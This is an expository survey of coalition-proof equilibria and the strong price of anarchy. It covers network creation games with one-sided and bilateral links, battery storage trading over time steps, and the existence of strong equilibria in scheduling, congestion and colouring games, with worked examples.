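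## Building networks (2003 to 2025)

The players in a colouring game have fixed neighbours. In a network creation game they also choose their neighbours, and pay for them. Alex Fabrikant and four co-authors introduced the standard version in 2003. Each player is a node and can buy a link to any other player for a price α. The buyer pays the whole price, but everyone can use the link, in both directions. A player's cost is

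$$\alpha \times \text{number of links bought} \;+\; \text{total distance to all other players},$$

where the distance between two players is the number of links on the shortest route between them, or infinity if there is no route.

If α is below 2, the cheapest network links every pair of players directly. If α is 2 or more, it is a star, in which the only links are between one central player and each of the others. A star with n players has a total cost of (n − 1)(α + 2n − 2).

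The worst known Nash equilibria cost about three times the optimum, but nobody has proved a constant bound for every α. The missing case is α close to n, where the best bound is $2^{O(\sqrt{\log n})}$, which grows more slowly than any power of n. This bound comes from earlier work that Demaine, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2009) summarise in *The Price of Anarchy in Cooperative Network Creation Games*.

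### At most twice the optimum

When coalitions of every size can form, the question has a simple answer. Andelman and colleagues proved that the strong price of anarchy is at most 2 for every α ≥ 2:

1. Take any Nash equilibrium and any player v, and let D be v's total distance to the others. Fix a tree of shortest routes from v. Every other player could keep only the links they bought that belong to this tree, and buy one more link to v. They would then be at most one step further from everybody than v is. Since nobody gains by doing this, the total cost is at most (n − 1)(2α + n − 1 + D).
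2. Now take a strong equilibrium, and suppose that everyone who bought a link has a total distance above 3n − 5. Let all these buyers form a coalition, and pick a player r who bought nothing. Each buyer links to r and uses their remaining links to connect the other players. The old network had at least n − 1 links, so there are enough, and no buyer pays for more than before. Each buyer is now one step from r, two from the other buyers and at most three from anyone else, so their total distance is at most 3n − 5. They all gain, which is impossible. If every player bought a link, they can all gain by forming a star instead.
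3. Some buyer therefore has a total distance of at most 3n − 5. With this player as v, step 1 gives a total cost of at most 2(n − 1)(α + 2n − 3), which is less than twice the cost of a star.

The coalition in step 2 may contain all n players, and Andelman and colleagues left the bound for smaller coalitions open.

Janus and de Keijzer (2017) showed in *On Strong Equilibria and Improvement Dynamics in Network Creation Games* that the worst case is at least 3/2. The exact value could be anywhere from 3/2 to 2, although later papers sometimes cite 3/2 as an upper bound.

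In their example, a central player R buys links to k + 1 players. Another A − 1 players each buy a link to R and links to k − 1 players of their own. Most pairs are then four steps apart, compared with two in a star. If α is at least 2n, an extra link costs more than it could save, so a coalition can only rearrange the existing number of links. R already has the lowest possible total distance for that number of links. If some of the A − 1 intermediate players rearrange their links, the one who ends up furthest from R's part of the network does not gain.

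With A = 5, k = 4 and α = 2n = 44, this network's social cost is 1.23 times that of a star. With A = k = 100, which requires 10,002 players, the ratio is 1.49.

Janus and de Keijzer proved a conjecture of Andelman and colleagues that every star is a strong equilibrium for α ≥ 2, whichever of the two players buys each link. The price of stability in this range is therefore 1 for every k. If α is between 2 and n/2, players can reach a star from any tree through a sequence of improvements. But some sequences do not lead to a star, and for every α there are games in which coalitions can keep making improving moves forever.

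### Prices at which coalitions leave no equilibrium

For α between 1 and 2, no 3-strong equilibrium exists with six or more players. If three players have no links among themselves, each can buy one link so that the three form a triangle. Each then pays α, which is less than 2, and gets closer to both of the others, so all three gain. A 3-strong equilibrium therefore contains no such trio.

It contains no triangle either, because Andelman and colleagues show that one of the players in a triangle would gain by dropping a link. But any network of six or more players must contain either a triangle or three players with no links among them.

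With five players, a ring avoids both patterns, but all five gain by adding the links of a five-pointed star inside it, so no strong equilibrium exists. Games with three or four players do have strong equilibria.

A star in which the outer players buy the links is still 2-strong for these values of α. It is also the worst Nash equilibrium, and it costs less than 4/3 of the optimum. The k-strong price of anarchy is therefore below 4/3 for k = 1 and k = 2. With six or more players, it is undefined for larger k because no k-strong equilibrium exists, so larger coalitions only remove equilibria that already met this bound.

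The new triangle would not last, because a member who drops the link they just bought saves α > 1 and is only one step further from one player. Andelman and colleagues point out that their argument therefore does not rule out a coalition-proof equilibrium.

Demaine and colleagues allow coalitions of any size, but a coalition can change only one link at a time. Any player can contribute to the price of any link. Under these rules, the price of anarchy is at most a fixed power of log n for every α. If some pairs of players cannot link, it can be of order $n^{1/3}$.

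### Links that both ends pay for

In 2005, Jacomo Corbo and David Parkes studied a version in which a link exists only if both ends want it, and each end pays α. This is closer to friendship, which takes effort from both sides. For α ≥ 1, a star still has the lowest total cost, 2(n − 1)(α + n − 1).

A single player can now drop a link but cannot add one, so a network with no links is a Nash equilibrium even though no player can reach another. Corbo and Parkes therefore used pairwise stability, a concept from economics. A network is pairwise stable if no player gains by dropping a link and no two players both gain by adding a link between them.

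Even so, Demaine and colleagues report that the worst-case ratio is of order min{√α, n/√α}. For α = n = 10,000, this is of order 100. Requiring consent makes the loss larger because the player who needs a link most cannot pay the other player's share of it.

For example, suppose α = 50 and 100 players each have a single link, to a central player r. A chain of five more players, p1 to p5, also starts at r. A link between p5 and r would reduce p5's total distance by 406, so p5 would buy it in the one-sided game. But the link would reduce r's total distance by only 6, so r refuses to pay 50.

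Every other new link has the same problem. The player nearer to r gets closer only to some of the players in the chain and never saves more than 10. The network is therefore pairwise stable.

### From swaps to coalitions of three

In *The Impact of Cooperation in Bilateral Network Creation*, Friedrich, Lenzner and colleagues (2022) studied how far additional cooperation would reduce this loss. Most of their results are for trees, which are connected networks without cycles.

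The simplest addition is a swap, in which a player drops one link and adds another. The player and the new partner must both gain, but the old partner does not have to agree. In the example, r can swap p1 for p2. It still pays for the same number of links, and it gets one step closer to four players and one step further from p1. Player p2 pays 50 for an extra link but gets one step closer to r and the 100 players around r, which saves 101.

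Swaps reduce the ratio on trees to at most 2 + 2 log₂ α. Every tree has a player whose removal would leave no piece with more than n/2 players, and we take that player as the root. The player just above any branch would like to link to the middle of the branch instead of its top, to be closer on average to the players in it. If the middle were more than 2α/n steps below the top, the player there would also gain, by getting closer to at least half of all players. In a stable tree, the number of players in a branch therefore halves at least every 2α/n + 1 steps, which limits the tree's depth.

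Friedrich and colleagues prove that on trees, if nobody gains from dropping, adding or swapping a single link, then no coalition of two gains either, even though a pair can make other changes, such as dropping several links at once. They also construct stable trees with a ratio of order log α, so log α is the right order for k = 2.

At the next level, one player can rebuild all their links at once. Each new partner must gain but cannot change any other links. If α ≤ √n, a player deep in the tree can afford links to the root and to many large branches. The root then pays for one link and gets closer to all those branches. If α is larger, the player may be unable to afford enough links to make the root gain.

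| Moves allowed | Worst-case ratio on trees |
|---|---|
| Drop one link, or add one if both ends gain | order of min{√α, n/√α} |
| Any move by one or two players | order of log α |
| One player rebuilds all their links | at most 4 if α ≤ √n, order of log α if α ≥ $n^{1/2+\varepsilon}$ |
| Any move by up to three players | at most 25 |

The growing bounds apply for α up to $n^{2-\varepsilon}$, where ε is any small positive constant. If α is at least of order n², the ratio is constant at every level.

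### Why three players are enough

A central player may refuse to pay for an extra link but accept a swap if a third player makes the swap worthwhile. The proof uses this to show that no player in a tree that is a 3-strong equilibrium can have two deep branches below them.

Let c = ⌈4α/n⌉ + 1. Suppose that two branches below a player u each reach at least 2c + 3 steps below u. In the first branch, let z be a player 2c + 3 steps below u. On the route from u to z, let x be the player c + 2 steps below u, and let y be the next player after x. Let x′, y′ and z′ be the corresponding players in the second branch.

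Now let x, z and z′ form a coalition. Player x drops the link to y and links to z instead, and z also links to z′. The effects are:

- Player z pays 2α for two new links, but gets c steps closer to at least half of all players, which saves more than 2α.
- Player z′ pays α for one new link, but gets at least c − 1 steps closer to at least half of all players, which saves at least 2α.
- Player x pays for the same number of links as before. They are at most c steps further from y and the players below y, but at least c + 1 steps closer to x′ and the players below x′.

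Only x could object, and x gains unless y's part of the tree contains more players than the part of x′. In the mirror-image coalition of x′, z′ and z, player x′ gains unless the part of y′ contains more players than the part of x. These two exceptions cannot both hold, because the part of x contains all of y's part, and the part of x′ contains all of the part of y′. At least one of the two coalitions therefore gains.

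The published proof omits the extra 1 in c. Without it, player z′ might gain nothing when α is at most n/4, but adding the 1 repairs the argument, and the bound of 25 still holds.

Since no player has two deep branches, every player is close to one long path down from the root. Swaps already ensure that the number of players further down this path halves every few steps. The average distance from the root is therefore of order 1 + α/n, so the total cost is within a constant factor of a star's.

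The same move can work in trees much smaller than the proof requires. Let α = 11, and let r be linked to ten players who have no other links. Two identical arms also start at r. In the first, r is linked to a1, a1 is linked to p and a2, and a2 is linked to a3. The second has b1, q, b2 and b3 in the same positions.

No pair can gain in this tree. For example, if a3 and b3 linked up, each would save 10 in distance but pay 11. Player a3 would like to link to a1, but a1 would not gain by accepting, even in exchange for the link to a2. Now suppose that a1 drops a2 and links to a3, who also links to b3:

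| Player | Total distance before | Total distance after | Extra payment for links | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 37 | 35 | 0 | 2 |
| a3 | 69 | 46 | 22 | 1 |
| b3 | 69 | 57 | 11 | 1 |

All three gain because the link between a3 and b3 also gives a1 a shorter route to b3. The total cost falls only from 1,276 to 1,266, while a star would cost 1,044. The tree is therefore not 3-strong, but this move alone does not lead to a good network.

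For realistic prices, the step from two players to three may matter less than the change from a logarithmic to a constant bound suggests. The upper bound for pairs, 2 + 2 log₂ α, is below 25 for α up to about 2,800. The lower bound for pairs proved by Friedrich and colleagues, (log₂ α)/4 − 17/8, exceeds 25 only when α is above $10^{32}$. The large improvement comes earlier, when swaps reduce the ratio from order √α to order log α.

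### Coalitions of every size on general networks

Some equilibria contain cycles even when links are expensive. With ten players and α = 18, a ring is a strong equilibrium of the two-sided game. A player who drops a link saves 18 but increases their total distance to the others by 20. Adding links can reduce a player's total distance by at most 16, which is less than the cost of one link. The ring's total cost is 1.26 times that of a star.

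For general networks, Friedrich and colleagues bound the ratio when coalitions of every size can form. Take any network G, and let X be the cost of its worst-off player. In a strong equilibrium, somebody must have a cost of at most X, since otherwise all n players would switch to G together. As in the one-sided game, the total distance of one player limits the total cost of the whole network. This gives

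$$\text{strong price of anarchy} \le \frac{X}{\alpha + n - 1}.$$

The best choice for G is a network that divides the costs evenly. A star is a poor choice because its centre pays for n − 1 links. In a balanced tree where each player has at most d others directly below them, nobody pays for more than d + 1 links, and no two players are more than about 2 log n/log d steps apart.

With d = 2, the ratio is at most 5 for α ≥ n log₂ n. Larger values of d give a bound of 3 + 2/ε for α up to $n^{1-\varepsilon}$, so the ratio is at most 7 for α up to √n. Between these ranges, the bound grows slightly more slowly than log n.

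Friedrich and colleagues conjecture that the ratio is constant for every α, but prove that this method cannot show it for α = n. At that price, for any given multiple of n, every sufficiently large network has some player whose cost exceeds it. It is also unknown whether coalitions of three are enough for a constant bound on general networks.

Unlike the one-sided game, this game has a strong equilibrium for every α. A star remains stable for α between 1 and 2 because three outer players who form a triangle must each pay for two links in this game, which costs each player 2α and saves only 2.

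### Links with different lengths

Gawendowicz, Lenzner and Weyand (2025), in *Cooperation in Bilateral Generalized Network Creation*, give every possible link a length. Two players who build a link each pay α times its length, and the distance between any two players is the length of the shortest route between them. With arbitrary lengths, the worst-case ratio is at least α + 1, even when coalitions of every size can form.

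Three players are enough to show this. Let α = 99. The link between players 1 and 2 has length 0, the link between 2 and 3 has length 1, and the link between 1 and 3 has length 100. Suppose the players build the first and the last of these:

| | Cost with the long link | Cost with the short link instead |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 10,000 | 1 |
| Player 2 | 100 | 100 |
| Player 3 | 10,100 | 101 |
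| Total | 20,200 | 202 |

The short link needs player 2's consent. Player 2 would pay 99 for it and be 99 closer to player 3, so player 2 gains nothing. Players 1 and 3 cannot drop the long link without losing their connection. The network is therefore a strong equilibrium, with a ratio of 100.

The example does not depend on player 2 being exactly indifferent. If the long link has length 99.9, player 2 would lose by building the short one, and the ratio is still 99.9.

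The same construction gives a ratio of α + 1 for other values of α and any number of players, three or more. The worst-case ratio therefore grows without bound as α grows, however large the coalitions are. For each α, the ratio is at most 2(α + 1) in every pairwise stable network, so allowing larger coalitions lowers the worst case by at most a factor of two.

### When a direct link is never longer than a detour

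The three-player example needs a direct link 100 times as long as the detour through player 2. Physical distances obey the triangle inequality, so a direct link is never longer than a detour. In that case, larger coalitions do help. For α up to n, the ratio is of order α for pairwise stable networks and √α for strong equilibria.

A network can be inefficient even when no pair of players gains by changing it. Suppose one player, u, is far from a tight cluster of 100 others. The player in the middle of the cluster, v, is 1 from u, and the other 99 are 0.02 from v and 0.04 from each other. Let α = 100, and suppose everyone links only to u, so that even players in the cluster communicate through u. If two of them add a link, each pays at least 2 and gets 2 closer to the other, but no closer to anyone else. No pair gains, although the network costs about 34 times as much as one where everyone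 links to v.

Allowing coalitions of every size cannot reduce the ratio below order √α. In an example that shows this, most players are in one place, and about √α/2 others form a chain leading away from them, with neighbours at a distance of 1. Players in the chain who are not neighbours are only 2 apart, so shortcuts would bring everyone close together.

For any player in the chain, there are fewer than √α players further out, each less than √α away. A shortcut to them would therefore save the player less than α in distance, which is less than the shortcut would cost. So in every coalition, the member nearest the crowd has no reason to take part.

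To prove the matching upper bound, Gawendowicz and colleagues suppose that every player's total distance is too large. At least half of the players are close to a well-placed central player. If these players are badly connected to each other, they all gain by building a balanced tree together. Otherwise, players further away can each link to someone in this group, with no member receiving more than two new links, and everyone involved gains.

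The constants are large. For distances alone, the proof bounds the ratio by 380√α, which is lower than the simpler bound of α + 1 only when α is above about 144,000.

When α is between n and n², the upper and lower bounds for strong equilibria do not match. Above n², the worst-case ratio is of order n whether or not larger coalitions can form.

Gawendowicz and colleagues believe that a substantially lower ratio requires coalitions containing a fixed fraction of all players. They have not proved this, or even that the required size must grow with the number of players. Their proof of the upper bound relies on at least a quarter of the players moving at once, but smaller groups might also be able to improve the network.

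Their bad example for pairs doesn't settle the question either, because three players can gain by deviating from it together. Suppose v links to a neighbour a, who links to another neighbour b, and both a and b drop their expensive links to u. Player v pays 2 and saves 3.96 in distance, while a and b each gain about 100. For coalitions of three or any other fixed size, the worst-case ratio could therefore be between order √α and order α when α is at most n. It is also unknown whether games with link lengths always have an equilibrium.

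## Trading stored electricity: the coalition needed grows with the time horizon (2025)

Nobody knows how large coalitions must be for the best possible bound in network creation games, but Krogmann and colleagues found the exact coalition size at which the loss becomes finite in their battery game. This size depends on the number of time steps, not the number of players.

In each of the game's T time steps, some households have surplus electricity and others need it, and power lines of limited capacity connect them. Some households also own batteries. An operator announces a single price for buying and selling in each step. Each battery owner then commits to a plan for all T steps and earns their sales revenue minus the cost of their purchases. Owners do not use any of the electricity they trade. Social welfare is the amount of surplus energy that reaches households that need it.

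### Which trades are admissible

Given everyone's plans, the operator routes electricity to meet as much demand as possible. An owner's plan is admissible if every routing that achieves this maximum carries out the owner's purchases and sales in full. Otherwise the owner pays a penalty larger than any possible profit. An owner who does nothing earns 0, so nobody makes a loss in equilibrium.

This rule stops owners from buying energy that isn't there, selling energy that nobody needs, or making superfluous trades. Suppose there is one unit of surplus at noon and one buyer in the evening. If two owners both plan to store the unit, the operator could use either battery, so neither plan is necessary and both owners pay the penalty. But if one owner's plan lets more energy through, it can make a rival's plan unnecessary, and then only the rival pays.

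### Three batteries in a row

Let T = 4, and let three battery owners live in a row. The only surplus is one unit at owner 1's house in step 1, and the only buyer is at owner 3's house in step 4. The line from house 1 to house 2 has capacity only in step 2, and the line from house 2 to house 3 only in step 3. The unit can therefore reach the buyer in only one way:

| Step | Price | Trade |
|---|---|---|
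| 1 | 1 | Owner 1 buys the surplus unit |
| 2 | 2 | Owner 1 sells it and owner 2 buys it |
| 3 | 3 | Owner 2 sells it and owner 3 buys it |
| 4 | 4 | Owner 3 sells it to the buyer |

If all three trade, each earns 1 and the welfare is 1. If nobody trades, the welfare is 0. A single owner or a pair cannot get the unit to the buyer, so they would only incur the penalty. Nobody trading is therefore a 2-strong equilibrium, and the ratio is infinite for k = 1 and k = 2. It is not a 3-strong equilibrium, because all three owners would gain by trading together.

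For any larger T, the same construction uses T − 1 owners, each of whom stores the unit for one step. A coalition of at most T − 2 owners lacks at least one battery, so everyone has to move at once, as in the scheduling game with m rotated jobs. The k-strong price of anarchy is therefore infinite for every k up to T − 2, whatever prices the operator chooses.

The threshold therefore depends partly on how finely the model divides time. If prices rise throughout a day divided into four six-hour steps, coalitions of three are large enough for a finite bound. If the same day is divided into 24 hourly steps, coalitions need 23 members.

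Prices do matter once the coalition is large enough. If they were 1, 3, 2 and 4 instead, owners 1 and 3 would earn 2 each, but owner 2 would buy at 3 and sell at 2. The coalition would gain 3 in total, but owner 2 would refuse to join without a side payment, so "nobody trades" would be stable against coalitions of every size. The same happens whenever the price fails to rise at even one step.

### Why coalitions of T − 1 lose at most a factor of T

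If the price rises at every step, Krogmann and colleagues prove that every (T − 1)-strong equilibrium has at least 1/T of the optimal welfare. Let F be the amount of energy that reaches demand in such an equilibrium. The proof has three steps:

1. A standard fact about network flows is that the change from the equilibrium to the optimum splits into small reroutings. Each one delivers a little more energy to demand. It may increase the amount that some batteries carry from one step to the next and reduce the amount that others carry. If one rerouting reduces a battery's load over some interval, no other rerouting increases that load.
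2. Suppose that one of these reroutings reduces no battery's load. Energy in storage only moves forward in time, so the rerouting needs at most T − 1 batteries. Each of their owners would buy some energy earlier or sell some later than before. Since prices rise, all of them would strictly gain, and they would form a coalition. This is impossible in a (T − 1)-strong equilibrium, so every rerouting must reduce some battery's load.
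3. In the equilibrium, each unit of energy spends at most T − 1 intervals in batteries. Adding up the loads over all batteries and intervals therefore gives at most (T − 1)F. Every rerouting takes at least as much out of some battery as it adds to welfare, even if it also puts energy into others. All the reroutings together cannot take out more than the batteries carried in the equilibrium, so they add at most (T − 1)F to welfare. The optimum is therefore at most F + (T − 1)F = TF.

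The proof uses rising prices only in step 2, where they guarantee that every member of the coalition strictly gains. If one member broke even, the coalition would not deviate and the proof would fail.

The remaining factor of T comes from reroutings that take energy out of someone's battery. The battery's owner might lose money, so the proof assumes that such reroutings may never happen.

The other owners can sometimes make that owner's plan unnecessary. Krogmann and colleagues give an example with two time steps and five households in a row, A to E, each with a battery. A and B have one unit of surplus each in step 1, while D and E need one unit each in step 2. Every line carries one unit from left to right per step.

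If only C stores energy, one unit gets through. No other owner can help alone, because C's trade already fills the line from B to C in step 1 and the line from C to D in step 2. This is a Nash equilibrium with a ratio of 2, so the bound of T is exact for T = 2 and k = 1. But A and E can deviate together. A stores its own surplus and sends it to D in step 2, while E receives B's surplus in step 1 and keeps it. Both units then get through, C's trade becomes unnecessary, and C incurs the penalty. For T = 2, the worst case for pairs might therefore be better than the bound.

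### Holding energy too long

For longer horizons, even unlimited coalitions cannot reduce the worst case below order T. Suppose a single owner has a battery that holds one unit. Each odd step has one unit of surplus, and each even step has one unit of demand. Prices are 1, 2, 3 and so on.

With T = 4, the best plan for welfare is to buy in steps 1 and 3 and sell in steps 2 and 4. This delivers two units and earns the owner 2. The owner can earn 3 by buying in step 1 and selling in step 4, but then the battery stays full in between and delivers only one unit. In general, the optimum delivers ⌊T/2⌋ units and the only equilibrium delivers one, so the ratio is ⌊T/2⌋.

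The example also works with many players. With 100 such owners, 100 units of surplus in each odd step and 100 units of demand in each even step, all the owners hold their energy until the end. Each already earns the highest profit that one battery allows, so no coalition can increase any owner's profit.

For rising prices, the worst-case ratios among games that have a k-strong equilibrium are:

| Time steps T | k up to T − 2 | k = T − 1 |
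|---|---|---|
| 4 | unbounded | between 2 and 4 |
| 12 | unbounded | between 6 and 12 |
| 24 | unbounded | between 12 and 24 |

The lower bounds also apply to larger coalitions. The loss is therefore finite when k ≥ T − 1, but no coalition size keeps it below a constant as T grows.

The severity of this loss depends on the welfare measure, which counts every delivered unit equally. If prices reflect how much buyers value electricity, the owner's choice is better, because moving one unit from step 1 to step 4 creates a value of 3, while the two shorter trades together create only 2. The measure makes more sense for an operator who wants to waste as little renewable energy as possible.

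### Prices that coalitions cannot overcome

If all prices are equal, no trade makes a profit or a loss. No coalition can gain by deviating, so every outcome in which all plans are admissible is a k-strong equilibrium for every k. These equilibria include the optimum, so the price of stability is 1. They also include the outcome in which nobody trades, so the price of anarchy is infinite for every k. Krogmann and colleagues add that equal prices are unrealistic and give owners no reason to choose the optimum over other equilibria.

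If prices fall at every step, storing energy always loses money. In the only equilibrium, nobody trades, so even the price of stability is infinite. A coalition doesn't help, because its members would all lose.

A more natural rule makes the price negative when the whole network has too much electricity, positive when it has too little, and zero when supply and demand balance. Real markets can behave similarly. According to SMARD, the German regulator's market data site, negative wholesale prices occur when supply exceeds demand. The regulator, Bundesnetzagentur (2026), counted 573 hours with negative prices in 2025, out of 8,760.

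This rule can also make the best equilibrium infinitely bad. In an example with two owners and three steps, the prices are 0, −5 and 10. The price in step 2 is negative because of a surplus in a part of the network that neither owner can reach. Owner A can buy a unit for nothing in step 1 but would have to pay 5 to sell it to owner B in step 2. B would receive that 5 and another 10 for selling the unit in step 3. Together they would gain 10, but A would lose 5 and therefore refuses, so the unit never reaches its buyer. Without side payments, no coalition can make the trade happen.

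Real prices also rise and fall within a day. According to SMARD, Germany's lowest price in the second quarter of 2025 was about −€250 per megawatt-hour, on an early afternoon in May, and its highest was about €289, on an evening in June. Storing solar energy from midday until evening can therefore be profitable, but the bound of T covers only periods in which the price rises at every step.

### Games with no equilibrium

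With two time steps, a Nash equilibrium exists for any prices. With more steps, Krogmann and colleagues found that a game may have none. A six-step game with rising prices shows how this can happen. Two owners, A and B, have large batteries in the same place. One unit of surplus is available in each odd step, and one unit of demand in each even step:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
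| Surplus or demand | surplus | demand | surplus | demand | surplus | demand |
| Price | 1 | 11 | 12 | 22 | 23 | 33 |

The optimum delivers each unit one step later, which takes three trades with a profit of 10 each. With only two owners, one must take part in at least two of these trades. Suppose A makes the first two trades and B makes the third. A sells at 11 and then buys at 12, so A would earn 1 more by keeping the first unit until step 4.

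The demand in step 2 then goes unmet, and the surplus in step 3 goes unused. B can respond by planning all three short trades, which raises B's profit from 10 to 30. Since this delivers more energy, A's plan becomes unnecessary and A has to withdraw. But once A has gone, B also prefers to hold energy for longer, so A can return and push B out. No combination of plans is stable, even if the owners split the trades between them in fractions.

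A game with no Nash equilibrium has no k-strong equilibrium for any k. The bound of T therefore applies only to games with a (T − 1)-strong equilibrium, and rising prices do not guarantee that one exists.

### What the model leaves out

Krogmann and colleagues describe their model as deliberately stylised. For example, it ignores storage losses. NLR's *Utility-Scale Battery Storage*, a cost and performance baseline from a US national laboratory, assumes that a battery returns 85 per cent of the energy it takes in. At that rate, an owner must sell at about 18 per cent above the buying price to break even. About 61 per cent of the energy would survive a chain of three batteries, and about 2 per cent a chain of 23. The ratio in the chain example would still be infinite for small coalitions, but in a long chain there would be little energy left to lose.

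The model also lets the operator send electricity along any line with spare capacity. In a real grid, physical laws determine how power divides between lines. The simulations in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (Seredyński and Tsaousoglou, 2026) include a standard approximation of these laws.

The most important assumption for coalitions is that trades do not affect prices. This is reasonable for a single household, but less so for large batteries, which made up more than half of Europe's new storage capacity in 2025, according to SolarPower Europe's *European battery storage surges in 2025 as utility-scale drives next growth phase* (2026). Owners who can influence prices have a reason to hold back electricity, and a coalition can do this more effectively than a single owner.

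Jiang, Nie and Skoulakis (2026), in *The Welfare Gap of Strategic Storage*, study such a market, in which the price rises linearly with demand and welfare is the reduction in generation costs. With n identical batteries, the game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, and the worst-case ratio is

$$\frac{(n+1)^2}{n(n+2)}.$$

The price of anarchy is 4/3 for one battery and about 1.008 for ten. If all ten owners acted as one, the worst case would return to 4/3. When no physical limits restrict the batteries, two owners can each earn 12.5 per cent more if both trade a quarter less than in equilibrium. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore not 2-strong, so the game has no 2-strong equilibrium, even though its price of anarchy is close to 1 with ten batteries.

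*Market Power and Platform Design in Decentralized Electricity Trading* (Eschenbaum and Greber, 2026) simulates households that use electricity as well as trade it, buy it at a higher price than they sell it, and don't know how much the others have stored. Owners who account for their influence on prices discharge less in the evening, which raises the community's cost of trading with the outside grid by about 6 per cent. Most of this effect disappears when three owners control the storage instead of one, so a coalition of the three could bring it back.

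Owners may not need an explicit agreement. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou simulated four electricity generators whose bids came from independent learning programs. In some cases, the programs learned to keep profits above the competitive level without being told to collude.

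## Whether any equilibrium survives larger coalitions (1997 to 2026)

A bound on the k-strong price of anarchy limits how bad a k-strong equilibrium can be, so it applies only to games that have one. Andelman and colleagues therefore prove that such an equilibrium exists before they bound its inefficiency.

Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium if players can randomise, but most games have no strong equilibrium, even with randomisation.

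### Congestion games

In 1997, Ron Holzman and Nissan Law-Yone characterised the congestion games that have strong equilibria. In the easiest case, each player uses a single resource, such as one of several roads, and every user of a resource has the same cost, which rises with the number of users. Every Nash equilibrium is then strong. If a coalition moves and some resource ends up with more users than before, a member who moved there has at least as high a cost as if they had moved there alone, which would have been no improvement. If every resource keeps the same number of users, the members have only exchanged places, so their total cost is unchanged and they cannot all gain.

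This argument fails if players differ in size. In the earlier example with six jobs on three identical machines, two large jobs and two small ones exchanged places and all four gained.

Ola Rozenfeld and Moshe Tennenholtz (2006) studied the opposite case, in which a resource becomes better for its users as more players choose it. They characterised the sets of options that guarantee a strong equilibrium. Apt and colleagues report that one again exists if each player uses a single resource. A simple procedure finds it by taking the resource that would give its users the highest payoff if everyone who can use it did so, and assigning all those players to it. No player in the game can get a higher payoff, so these players have no reason to leave. The procedure then repeats this step with the remaining players and resources.

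A game may have no strong equilibrium even if lone improving moves always come to an end. In a potential game, a single function changes by exactly the mover's gain whenever one player moves, so lone improving moves must eventually stop. The prisoner's dilemma is a potential game. In the earlier version, where defecting always raises a player's payoff by 1, the function is the number of defectors. A joint return to cooperation lowers this function although both players gain, and the game has no strong equilibrium.

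### Sorting the machine loads

Every scheduling game has an outcome that is k-strong for every k. To prove this, Andelman and colleagues list the machine loads in each outcome from highest to lowest, and compare two lists at the first place where they differ. The outcome with the smallest list is the one they need. A slightly shortened version of their proof has three steps:

1. Suppose that a coalition leaves this outcome and every member gains. Consider only the machines that members join or leave, and let L be the highest load on any of them before the move.
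2. If a member joins a machine, the new load there is that member's new cost. This is less than the member's old cost, which was at most L. If members only leave a machine, its load falls, so it also ends up below L.
3. All these machines now have loads below L, and the other machines have not changed. The new list is therefore smaller than the smallest list, which is impossible.

In the six-job example, the coalition's move changes the list from 10, 7, 7 to 9, 9, 6. The smallest list is 8, 8, 8, which is the optimum. Every profitable coalition move makes the list smaller, so any sequence of such moves must end in a strong equilibrium.

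### Randomised deviations

This result depends on coalitions using pure strategies. In the earlier three-job example, the two jobs that share a machine lower their expected load from 2 to 1⅞ if each crosses to the other machine with probability 1/4:

| What the two jobs do | Probability | Their loads |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay | 9/16 | 2 and 2 |
| One crosses | 6/16 | 1 for the job that stays, 2 for the other |
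| Both cross | 1/16 | 3 and 3 |

Randomising divides the benefit of a crossing between the two jobs, at a small risk that both will cross.

So no pure Nash equilibrium of this game is 2-strong when coalitions can randomise, but the game still has a strong equilibrium in mixed strategies. In that equilibrium, two of the jobs take one machine each, and the third chooses between the machines by a fair coin toss. The three jobs then face expected loads of 1.5, 1.5 and 2, respectively.

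In many other games, not even a mixed equilibrium survives. Andelman and colleagues prove that a game with at least five identical machines and more than three times as many jobs as machines, all of equal size, has no 4-strong equilibrium. With sixteen equal jobs on five machines, for example, some outcome withstands pure deviations by coalitions of any size, but no outcome, pure or mixed, withstands randomised deviations by coalitions of up to four jobs. If jobs can differ in size, there is a game with two machines and three jobs in which no outcome withstands randomised deviations even when coalitions are limited to pairs.

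### Pairs in colouring games

The colouring games of Apt and colleagues, in which players earn 1 for each matching neighbour, always have a 2-strong equilibrium but may not have a 3-strong one. The difference comes from the effect of a coalition's move on total welfare:

$$\text{change in welfare} = 2 \times (\text{members' total gain} - \text{increase in matches between members}).$$

Outsiders gain or lose as much from their matches with members as the members do. But the members' total gain already counts a match between two members twice, so the formula has to subtract it.

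When a pair moves, its members gain at least 2 in total and create at most one match between themselves, so welfare rises by at least 2. Welfare also rises by at least 2 when a player moves alone. Since welfare is at most twice the number of links, the number of these moves can't exceed the number of links.

Three players who are all linked to each other gain at least 3 in total when they switch together, but they can create three matches between themselves. Welfare may then stay the same, so the argument no longer rules out endless moves. Larger coalitions can reduce welfare. Suppose five players are all linked to each other, and each matches three outside neighbours who have only one colour available. If the five switch to a common colour, each earns 4 instead of 3, but total welfare falls from 30 to 20.

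Some colouring games avoid this problem. If there are only two colours, two coalition members who both switch will match afterwards only if they matched before, so welfare rises by twice the members' gain. Apt and colleagues also prove that every sequence of profitable coalition moves ends in a strong equilibrium if every player is linked to every other, or if each connected part of the network has at most one cycle.

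### Ten players with no 3-strong equilibrium

Their counterexample has ten players. Six of them form an octahedron: T at the top and B at the bottom are each linked to P, Q, R and S, who form a ring in that order. Each of the six can choose between two colours:

- T, P and Q can choose red.
- B, Q and R can choose blue.
- T, R and S can choose green.
- B, S and P can choose yellow.

Each of the other four players has one link and one colour. P is linked to the red one, Q to the blue one, R to the green one and S to the yellow one.

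Suppose T, P and Q are red, B and S are yellow, and R is green. Coalitions of three can then move as follows:

| Step | Players who switch | New colour | Payoffs before | Payoffs after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B, Q, R | blue | 1, 2, 1 | 2, 3, 2 |
| 2 | T, R, S | green | 1, 2, 1 | 2, 3, 2 |
| 3 | B, S, P | yellow | 1, 2, 1 | 2, 3, 2 |
| 4 | T, P, Q | red | 1, 2, 1 | 2, 3, 2 |

After step 4, everyone has the same colour as at the start. Every member of every coalition gained, but total welfare stayed at 14 because the players outside each coalition lost as much as its members gained.

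Six players have two colours each, so the game has only 64 outcomes. Apt and colleagues use the game's symmetry to show that in every one, some coalition of at most three players can gain by deviating. The game therefore has no 3-strong equilibrium. A cycle of moves alone would not prove this, since a stable outcome could exist outside the cycle. The general efficiency bound for ten players and k = 3 is 9, but it does not apply here because there is no such equilibrium.

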